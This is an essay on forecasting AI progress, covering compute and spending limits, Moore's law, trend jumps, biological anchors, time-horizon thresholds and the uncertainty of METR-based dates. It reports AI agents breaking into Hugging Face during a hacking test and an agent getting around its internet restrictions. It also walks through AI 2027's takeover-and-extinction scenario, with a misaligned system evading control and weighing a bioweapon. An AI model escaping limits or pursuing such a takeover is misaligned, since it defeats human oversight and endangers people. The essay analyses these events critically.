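Data looks like the scarcest input. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. That is about 7% a year, while training compute grows fivefold each year. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. Developers have also found ways to generate data, though Alexander asks how long they can keep finding new ones.

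Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, with a range from two to six.

Looking at causes doesn't avoid Hume's problem, because each of these figures also follows a trend that may or may not continue. But unlike a trend in time horizons, a trend in spending or electricity has limits that a forecaster can look up.

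### How long an input can keep growing

If an input grows by a factor g each year, and its limit grows by a smaller factor m, the time until they meet is

years = log(limit now / input now) / log(g / m)

One limit is the cash that technology companies earn. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by 23%.

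The formula can reproduce the result from earlier figures. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), the five companies had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending in the first nine months of 2025. The growth rates in the same article imply that they earned about $421 billion and spent about $277 billion. So

log(421 / 277) / log(1.70 / 1.23) = 1.29 years

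If we count from May 2025, the middle of that period, spending should overtake cash around the end of August 2026. Epoch's fit to quarterly data also put the crossover in the third quarter of 2026.

The five companies reached the limit when expected. Between January and September 2026 they earned $542.9 billion from their operations and spent $556.9 billion. Spending still rose to a record in the third quarter, when Alphabet alone invested $51.4 billion, which left it $9.1 billion short of cash, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and the five companies cut their share buybacks by 83%. Further growth now depends on investors and lenders, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell more than 5.8% during October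 as investors began to doubt the returns.

The world's stock of AI chips is a harder limit. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. Epoch's author supposes that the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's total triples. By the formula, they would reach 80% in

log(0.8 / 0.2) / log(4 / 3) = 4.8 years

After that they could hardly grow faster than the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The author thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that speedup, progress would still continue, because even a constant budget adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

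Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, contributing around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months stop making sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish with a better model. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could compensate by training on more chips at once.

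Large projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time investors wait for returns. If investors refuse to commit more money until those returns arrive, OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2035 instead of 2030. OpenAI's spending shows no sign of this slowdown yet. It was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made the estimate and has since been growing threefold a year. But the effect should be small at first and increase with scale.

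### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much later the time-horizon milestones would come if computing power grew more slowly. They assume that

time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is a function that the data have to reveal. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

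dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to training and another fixed share to experiments, everything on the right-hand side of the first equation depends on how fast its total computing power grows.

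From 2019 to 2025, computing power and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if each doubling of computing power multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and his co-authors applied this rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which spending follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The projected 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

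Two quantities that both grow steadily over the same years will look proportional even if neither affects the other. So Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that is real, the delays are much longer, with a week-long horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

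The model does not easily explain why the doubling time of horizons later fell from about seven months to 131 days. In the model, horizons can grow faster only if computing power does, so computing power would have had to grow over 50% faster. Epoch reports no such change in training compute, though its data on recent closed models are limited. The most likely explanation is that reasoning models were an unusually large improvement in algorithms, which the model leaves out because it assumes smooth algorithmic progress. It also leaves out any speed-up from AI systems that do research, because it assumes that computing power, not labour, limits algorithmic progress.

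The faster trend also changes which horizons a slowdown would delay. If a month-long horizon at 50% reliability arrives in mid-2027, a slowdown that begins in 2028 would not delay it. At 80% reliability, starting from 3.1 hours in April 2026, the same trend reaches a month-long horizon in about May 2028. Longer horizons would arrive later still, and the slowdown would delay them most. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post about limits on chips and training data, places the slowdown at about the same time.

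### Moore's law and the cost of a straight line

People who expect trends to continue often point to Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held well enough for around half a century, though no single method lasted that long. For decades chipmakers mainly shrank the same flat transistor. In 2007 they switched to new materials because the insulating layer had become so thin that current leaked through it. A few years later they began building upright, fin-shaped transistors, and by 2019 they were printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

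Chip density grew at a steady exponential rate, but sustaining that growth took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes far less. They find the same pattern in other industries.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft of the paper, questions whether "harder" is the right word. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it hardly seems surprising that it takes more people than the first. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make exponential growth the default expectation, because if progress naturally comes in equal steps, exponential growth needs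 even more explaining.

Moore's law shows that an industry can keep a trend going for decades if it can keep increasing its effort. An 18-fold increase in researchers over some four decades is about 7% a year, which a growing industry can sustain. The cost of training AI models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, a rate that produces an 18-fold increase in two years and four months. Researchers and dollars are different inputs, but the growth rates are so far apart that the long life of Moore's law is little reason to expect AI trends to last as long.

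### Trends that jump ahead

Progress can also jump ahead of a trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues last revised substantially in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. They calculated how many years early each new data point came, given the previous rate of progress. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' progress in five and reached 800 95 years early.

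Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a jump of at least a century that also clearly departed from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a message. But AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Even in this collection, only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of a century or more.

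Whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends in product features, such as the height of buildings, but in only two of the six trends in product performance, which is closer to what people wanted from the technology. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jumps between 1984 and 2018. The time horizon is probably closer to a performance measure, which is weak evidence against a sudden leap to month-long tasks.

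The study didn't look for trends that stalled, so it can't show whether upward breaks are more common than downward ones. The airspeed record may have had both. In 1956 a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, put the record 19 years ahead of its trend. The record then rose about eight times as fast as before, but it has hardly moved since 1965.

### People who react to the trend

Predicting a technological trend can help it continue, because the people who develop the technology can plan around the prediction. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that listed the improvements they would need and the year they would need them. They were using Moore's law as a schedule, and a company that fell behind it could expect to lose customers.

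AI companies sometimes slow their own training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

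A two-week pause hardly affects a projection. It is about a tenth of a doubling at 131 days per doubling, and the companies can keep building data centres during it. An open-ended pause could matter far more. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A decision like that can slow the trend in public models while the company's internal systems keep improving.

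These interruptions were responses to incidents, and nobody stopped training because of a projected trend. But more capable agents can do more damage when something goes wrong, so continued progress makes interruptions more likely. Anyone who simply extends the trend assumes that companies and governments won't respond more strongly than they have so far.

Commercial pressure pushes the other way. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the hourly price of an AI chip rose around 30% during the year to May. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for the use of its data centres. Better models bring in money, which pays for the chips to train the next ones. The largest investors evidently didn't hold back in response to the pauses of July to September, since capital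 spending reached a record $210 billion that quarter.

### When the plain trend does better

Anyone who lists the causes of a trend tends to see the obstacles more clearly than the solutions, because the obstacles already exist and many of the solutions don't. A forecaster who had assumed that AI spending couldn't exceed the technology companies' cash flow would have been wrong within months. People who expected solar power to level off no doubt had reasons too, but they would have made better forecasts by extending the trend. On this view, the listed causes leave out something more general, such as the money to be made, that keeps people looking for a new method whenever an old one stops producing gains. The trend reflects the effect of that search, even if nobody can say what the next method will be.

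Incentives to find new methods are a good reason to distrust a confident story about a bottleneck, but they don't justify ignoring causes. The claim that incentives will keep producing new methods is itself a claim about causes, and it can be wrong. Spain's economy had grown for about 15 years before the 2008 financial crisis, and then took until 2017 to regain its earlier size, although Spaniards had every incentive to get richer. The familiar success stories are also a biased sample, since people remember Moore's law and forget the trends that stopped. Nobody seems to have counted how often extending the trend predicts better than an explanation does in a fair selection of cases.

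Forecasters therefore disagree about whether to assume by default that a trend will continue. Alexander thinks that those who expect AI progress to fall short must either present a model or accept Lindy's law. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* predicts that the trends in AI's economic impact will slow down by default. It argues that AI research probably couldn't speed itself up enough to make up for this, because experiments need computing power and real-world data.

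The choice matters fairly little for predicting a month-long horizon in 2027, since most of the limits on inputs lie further ahead, but it matters a great deal for a horizon of a thousand work-years. That is 17 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6 and would arrive in 2032 at 131 days per doubling. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it grew by 70% a year until 2032, it would equal nearly a quarter of today's world output. Extending the trend that far therefore also means predicting either an investment boom of that size or a new source of progress that doesn't need one.

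## From a level on a graph to an extreme outcome

A forecaster who dates every level on a trend correctly still needs the outcome premise, and can't get it from data about the trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky once made up a law by which the lowest IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he points out that nobody could use this law to predict when the world will end, even if they knew it was true, because nobody knows what that IQ is today.

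Forecasters have mostly set their thresholds by comparing computers with brains or, since 2025, by choosing a length of task that an AI system must be able to complete. Each kind of threshold needs its own argument for why reaching it would lead to the outcome.

### Enough computing for a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to match human intelligence once they had about as much computing power as a brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because computer-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

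1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

He had used lower thresholds before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he describes how his expectations changed:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
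|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The threshold rose a hundredfold. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate the higher threshold accounts for only ten years of the delay. Lowering the assumed budget from a few billion dollars to the $1,000 price of a computer accounts for a little over thirty. The predicted date therefore depended more on what people would pay for a thinking machine than on how much computing a brain does.

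Faster hardware will bring human-level intelligence only if the software also improves. Moravec had some evidence that it would, since programs for reading print and recognising speech had improved about as fast as researchers got faster computers. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. By the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed the 10 trillion operations per second that Moravec had once thought sufficient, but no human-level machine followed. Moravec notes that robotics researchers couldn't use these supercomputers, so this wasn't a fair test of his view, but it shows that the hardware alone was not enough.

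Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, applied the same comparison to the whole human race. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Ten billion brains would together perform 10²⁶. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the world to add that much computing power every year from the early 2030s, and $1,000 to buy it by the mid-2040s. He predicted that the singularity, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, would come in 2045.

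The trend provides no reason to choose the last of these levels over the other two, which it reaches ten to twenty years earlier. Kurzweil's argument also depends on software that can turn the computing power of ten billion brains into something more useful than a very fast calculator. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledges that whether this software will exist is "more controversial" than whether the hardware will.

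Yudkowsky's objection to all such estimates is that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody thinks human-level AI should have arrived when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything, and he thinks they use calculations just as differently.

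One reply is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with the same computing power should manage it too. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, computers should have matched the eyesight and agility of spiders long before. He does think the computing power people need will fall as they learn more, and that the power available will one day exceed it. This is a reason to expect human-level AI eventually, but it doesn't supply a date.

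### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, compared brains with the computing used to *train* an AI system rather than to run one. She made several guesses at how much computing the training would take, which she called *biological anchors*. One counted the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI system would have to learn to plan. She took a weighted average and calculated when developers could afford that much effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

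These dates are right only if AI systems become transformative at roughly the amount of training that the anchors suggest, and if better methods act like extra computing power. Yudkowsky doubted both. He argued that researchers look for methods that need less computing, so anyone who built human-level AI in 2040 would use a method that nobody knew in 2020. He also found it hard to believe that the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. Those methods should have been able to do so if better algorithms only halved the computing needed every two or three years.

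Six years on, Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating the growth of effective compute. She had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Her anchors mattered much less, since removing all but the most plausible one hardly changes the model's dates.

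Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, roughly the increase Alexander has in mind. Getting there takes 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. If transformative AI actually needs a thousand times more than that, getting there takes only about five more years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

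Alexander also thinks the change of method Yudkowsky expected hadn't happened by 2026, although Yudkowsky's prediction of earlier dates has held up better than Cotra's median. He makes a stronger claim that the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go. Nobody can check this yet, because nobody has built transformative AI and found out how much training it takes. Cotra's outcome premise therefore remains untested, even though her model's claims about computing power have passed a test.

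### Six weeks or ten years

A time horizon avoids part of this problem because it measures what AI systems can do, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce. But they still have to say how long a horizon is enough, and Lifland said on AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about this.

Lifland says AI 2027's superhuman coder would help a company as much as having 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working at 30 times normal speed. His fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set the lower threshold for such a system, a month and a half, and Lifland set the higher one, ten years.

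Lifland's threshold of ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's of a month and a half, a difference of 6.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, Lifland's threshold comes about 25 months after Jurkovic's. If they double every seven months, the gap is 44 months. On AI 2027's superexponential curve, it is about eight months.

Titotal explains that Lifland set his threshold so high to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. Lifland thinks a ten-year horizon on those tasks might correspond to a much shorter one on the messier work of a real company. His threshold therefore combines two guesses, one about how much ability the job requires and one about how much the test overstates ability. Measurements of time horizons can't separate these guesses, and someone who disagrees with his number could be disagreeing with either.

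One reasonable argument for a lower threshold is that, as Alexander points out, most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. If the average employee of an AI company stays for less than a year, the company's work is already done by a series of people who each contribute a few months. But to work this way, AI systems must also be able to divide up a long project, notice when a part has gone wrong, and hand over what the next system needs to know. A score on separate tasks doesn't measure those abilities.

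### From automated coding to extinction

Automated coding isn't an extreme outcome in itself. AI 2027 needs several more steps to get from there to extinction, and most of them aren't based on a trend.

| Step in the ending where nearly everyone dies | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over all coding at the leading company | Trend and threshold |
| They take over the rest of AI research and surpass people at all mental work | Speed of research |
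| Their goals conflict with what people want | Goals |
| People see warning signs but don't stop or correct them | Control |
| Companies and governments let them make decisions and run factories | Deployment |
| They kill people instead of letting them live | Goals |

Even the second step relies mostly on judgement. Lifland and his colleagues estimated how many years people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divided by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. If people would need three years and AI makes research five times faster, reaching the next milestone takes about seven months. Lifland thinks the estimates of how long people would need are the weakest part of the method, because it's hard even to know how to ask experts about them.

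Lifland recalls that in his newer model even unlimited coding speeds up AI research by only about 15 times, because people still have to choose good experiments and need computing power to run them. He therefore expects any very fast acceleration to come mainly from better research judgement, which METR's tasks hardly test. His median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is now two years, but he gives a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

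The AI systems' goals in the story aren't based on a trend. The team listed goals an AI system might have and chose one. Lifland thinks they gave that goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. When the interviewer asked how they had decided that the systems would be misaligned (have goals that conflict with people's), he said this was probably just the typical view in the team when they began. He would like good forecasts of AI goals, but he doesn't know of a method that would produce them.

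Evidence about control is mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI systems can already act well outside their intended limits, but OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found out. The scenario requires systems that are better at avoiding detection, or companies less willing to stop.

The argument needs a separate step to get from an AI takeover to human extinction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources and it might care about them slightly. Several of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Someone can therefore accept every capability forecast in AI 2027 and still think its deadly ending is less likely than not.

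### Multiplying the steps

The probability that every step in a chain happens is a product of conditional probabilities. For four steps, A to D, it is

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Suppose that automated coding has arrived, and that someone gives an 80% chance to each of four further steps: AI research leads to superintelligence, the superintelligence has harmful goals, people fail to stop it, and it kills them. The chance of all four happening is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the outcome is less likely than not even though each step is likely. If the last step has a 50% chance, the total drops to 26%.

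Small changes to the probability of every step have a large effect on the total, so two people who disagree only mildly about each step can reach opposite conclusions. If each of the four steps has a probability of 60%, the total is 13%. If each has a probability of 95%, the total is 81%.

People usually don't do this multiplication when they read a story. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from when Joe Biden was president and Kamala Harris vice president. Harris becoming the next president was more likely than Biden being removed from office and Harris becoming president, because the second is only one way for the first to happen. Ranking the more detailed event as more likely is the *conjunction fallacy*.

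The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, they told people about Linda, who was outspoken and had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. They judged the probability by how well the description fitted Linda, and the added detail made it fit better. Forecasters made the same mistake about the future. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of such a break from any cause, and gave a lower figure. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

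A scenario like AI 2027 supplies many such reasons. In it, China steals the leading company's AI, the theft makes the Americans afraid to slow down, and that fear leads a committee to ignore the warning signs. Each event makes the next easier to believe, but it is also one more thing that has to happen for the scenario to come true. Lifland acknowledges that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. The team chose detail partly because a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write one, but the feeling isn't evidence that the events will happen.

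Critics make a different mistake when they conclude from a scenario's unlikely details that its outcome is also unlikely. This exact story is improbable, but extinction could happen in other ways. If China never steals the AI, fear of a rival American company might have the same effect.

### Steps that go together

Yudkowsky thinks multiplying the probabilities of steps misleads people so reliably that nobody should do it. He calls the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction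 markets put it at 75%.

A candidate who has won four times has probably shown that the forecaster underestimated him, so his chances in the next stage should go up. Conditional probabilities account for this in principle, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps had happened. They also tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a sceptic who splits an event into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

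A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, each of four steps has a 95% chance, and if it's hard, each has a 65% chance. Someone who looks at any one step by itself will say 80%, and multiplying gives 41%. But the correct total is

(0.95⁴ + 0.65⁴) / 2 = 50%

By the time three steps have happened, progress is probably easy, and the chance of the fourth has risen from 80% to 88%.

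Lifland makes a similar point about AI 2027. If AI systems automate coding soon, it will have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people expected, so the remaining steps to superintelligence will probably take less too. A fast transition would also leave less time to find and correct harmful goals. It's harder to see why quick progress in coding would make an AI system more likely to kill people once it's in control. Early success in coding is therefore better evidence about the other steps that depend on the difficulty of research than about the steps that depend on goals.

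Yudkowsky also objects that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. A list of stages treats all of them as necessary, and some may not be. Trump won enough delegates before the party convention, so Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention itself, never took place. If an outcome has several independent routes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them leads to it is

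1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Three routes with a 10% chance each give 27%.

This formula is just as easy to misuse. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a long list of routes can inflate a probability. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. If the forecaster overestimates each at 10%, the total rises to 65%.

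Yudkowsky is right that multiplying cautious guesses together gives a poor estimate, and Silver's forecast shows how wrong the result can be. But without the multiplication, it is harder to see which step people disagree about. Other routes to catastrophe also do little to support a date taken from a trend. If a catastrophe could happen without automated AI research, the time horizon at which AI systems automate that research can't be used to predict when it would happen.

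### High scores and smaller effects

Some evidence suggests that the steps after a high score take longer than one would expect from the score. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems solve problems in real open-source software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

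One possible explanation is that releasing software involves a lot of work besides writing code. If a share f of the work speeds up by a factor s, and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A rise of 180% means s is 2.8, and a rise of 30% means the whole job goes 1.3 times as fast. Both figures would hold if coding makes up about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The true share could be quite different, because 180% is the highest figure for activity, and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But the calculation shows why a large gain at one task can have a small effect on the result. The effect will grow if AI systems also learn to do the other 64%.

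The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

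The argument that new technology is adopted slowly is strongest against predictions of sudden mass unemployment or explosive economic growth. It doesn't show that AI will be adopted as slowly as electric motors were, since companies can start using a new AI model without buying machinery. The rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue suggests that many already do.

Reed argues that slow adoption would also hold back the abilities themselves. AI systems get good at what they can practise, he says, and they can practise coding because the internet is full of code and a computer can check whether it works. For most other jobs, the available text describes the work rather than recording someone doing it. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He thinks simulations wouldn't solve the problem, because automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation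 is right about a job they have never done. They would get better at their own tests without getting much better at anything else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

If Reed is right, AI can't go from automating AI research to superintelligence in every field until companies have used it widely and collected data from real work. He admits that part of the argument is a guess. The weak point is his claim that future AI systems won't be able to learn new jobs quickly from a few examples, as people do. He argues that researchers couldn't develop that ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on, but they might not need to test it on every job in the economy. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to look very different in fifty years.

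### Outcomes that need little adoption

Some extreme outcomes don't require AI to spread through the economy. Breaking into computer systems is the clearest case. An AI system can practise on other computers and see at once whether it has succeeded, so Reed's argument hardly applies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer had used them. Biological weapons are a less clear case, because software alone can't show whether a pathogen would behave as intended.

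A takeover might also need only a few users. In AI 2027, the misaligned system stays inside the company, because on the internet it would have far fewer chips and people might hunt it down. It helps to build its successor and becomes the adviser that executives and officials trust most. Millions of small businesses could ignore AI without hindering the system. Lifland believes that in this scenario people would have lost control by the end of 2027, although ordinary life would go on for another two years.

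Even in AI 2027, slow deployment would matter during those two years. Before the AI systems kill anyone, they want enough robots, power stations and chip factories to survive without people, and governments set aside special zones where they can build them. Lifland discusses another scenario, in which an AI system releases a biological weapon earlier and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it, so it doesn't need its own factories first. He thinks that would be harder to do. If it is, extinction would depend on how fast the factories are built and whether governments allow them, neither of which can be predicted from a graph of time horizons.

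## How uncertain the date should be

The projection of a month-long time horizon in June 2027 starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 and adds 3.8 doublings of 131 days each. Nobody knows the starting horizon or the doubling time exactly, and the choice of a month as the threshold is a matter of judgement. Changing one input at a time shows how precisely the date can be stated.

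| Input changed | New value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | | June 2027 |
| Doubling time | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Doubling time | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Starting horizon | 24 hours | February 2027 |
| Starting horizon | 6 hours | October 2027 |
| Threshold | Two work-months | October 2027 |

In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time is 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The choice of years alone therefore moves the predicted date by 13 months.

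Errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time can also combine. A 24-hour starting horizon and an 89-day doubling time give October 2026, while a 6-hour starting horizon and a 196-day doubling time give September 2028. An error in the starting horizon shifts every later date by a similar amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold. For a work-year, which is 7.4 doublings away, the fastest and slowest rates give dates 26 months apart.

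### How long is the horizon now?

The starting horizon is most uncertain for the best models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That range spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. Counting from the model's release in April 2026, a month-long horizon would arrive in October 2027 if the lower end is right and in November 2026 if the upper end is.

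To get such an interval, METR draws random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The interval therefore reflects luck in which tasks the test includes. Adding long tasks narrows it. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

But the interval doesn't account for errors in the task lengths. Alexander Barry tried to estimate their effect in METR's March note. He added more random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended that relationship back to zero error. This is also an extrapolation, and an unreliable one, since doubling the estimated error raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

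Barry's central estimate lowers that horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which moves the date from June to September 2027. If he also leaves out the public tasks, the horizon falls to 5 hours 20 minutes and the date moves to November. The horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5 hardly change, so a full correction would also flatten the trend and delay the date further.

He had also tried other curves for the relationship between task length and success. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, even before correcting for noise. After the correction, four curves give fairly similar horizons, between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

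Barry regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Most of his alternative results stay inside METR's wide intervals, but most are also lower than the published horizons of recent models. Someone who takes those horizons at face value is therefore more likely to predict a date that is too early than too late.

### Which years to fit

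Each of METR's doubling times correctly summarises the data from some period, so forecasters may be tempted to choose between them after seeing the dates they produce. Someone who expects rapid progress can argue that reasoning models changed the trend in 2024 and use 89 days, while someone who doesn't can treat the recent speed as temporary and use 196 days. Both may believe their reasons, but neither forecaster's confidence interval will include the uncertainty about which years to use.

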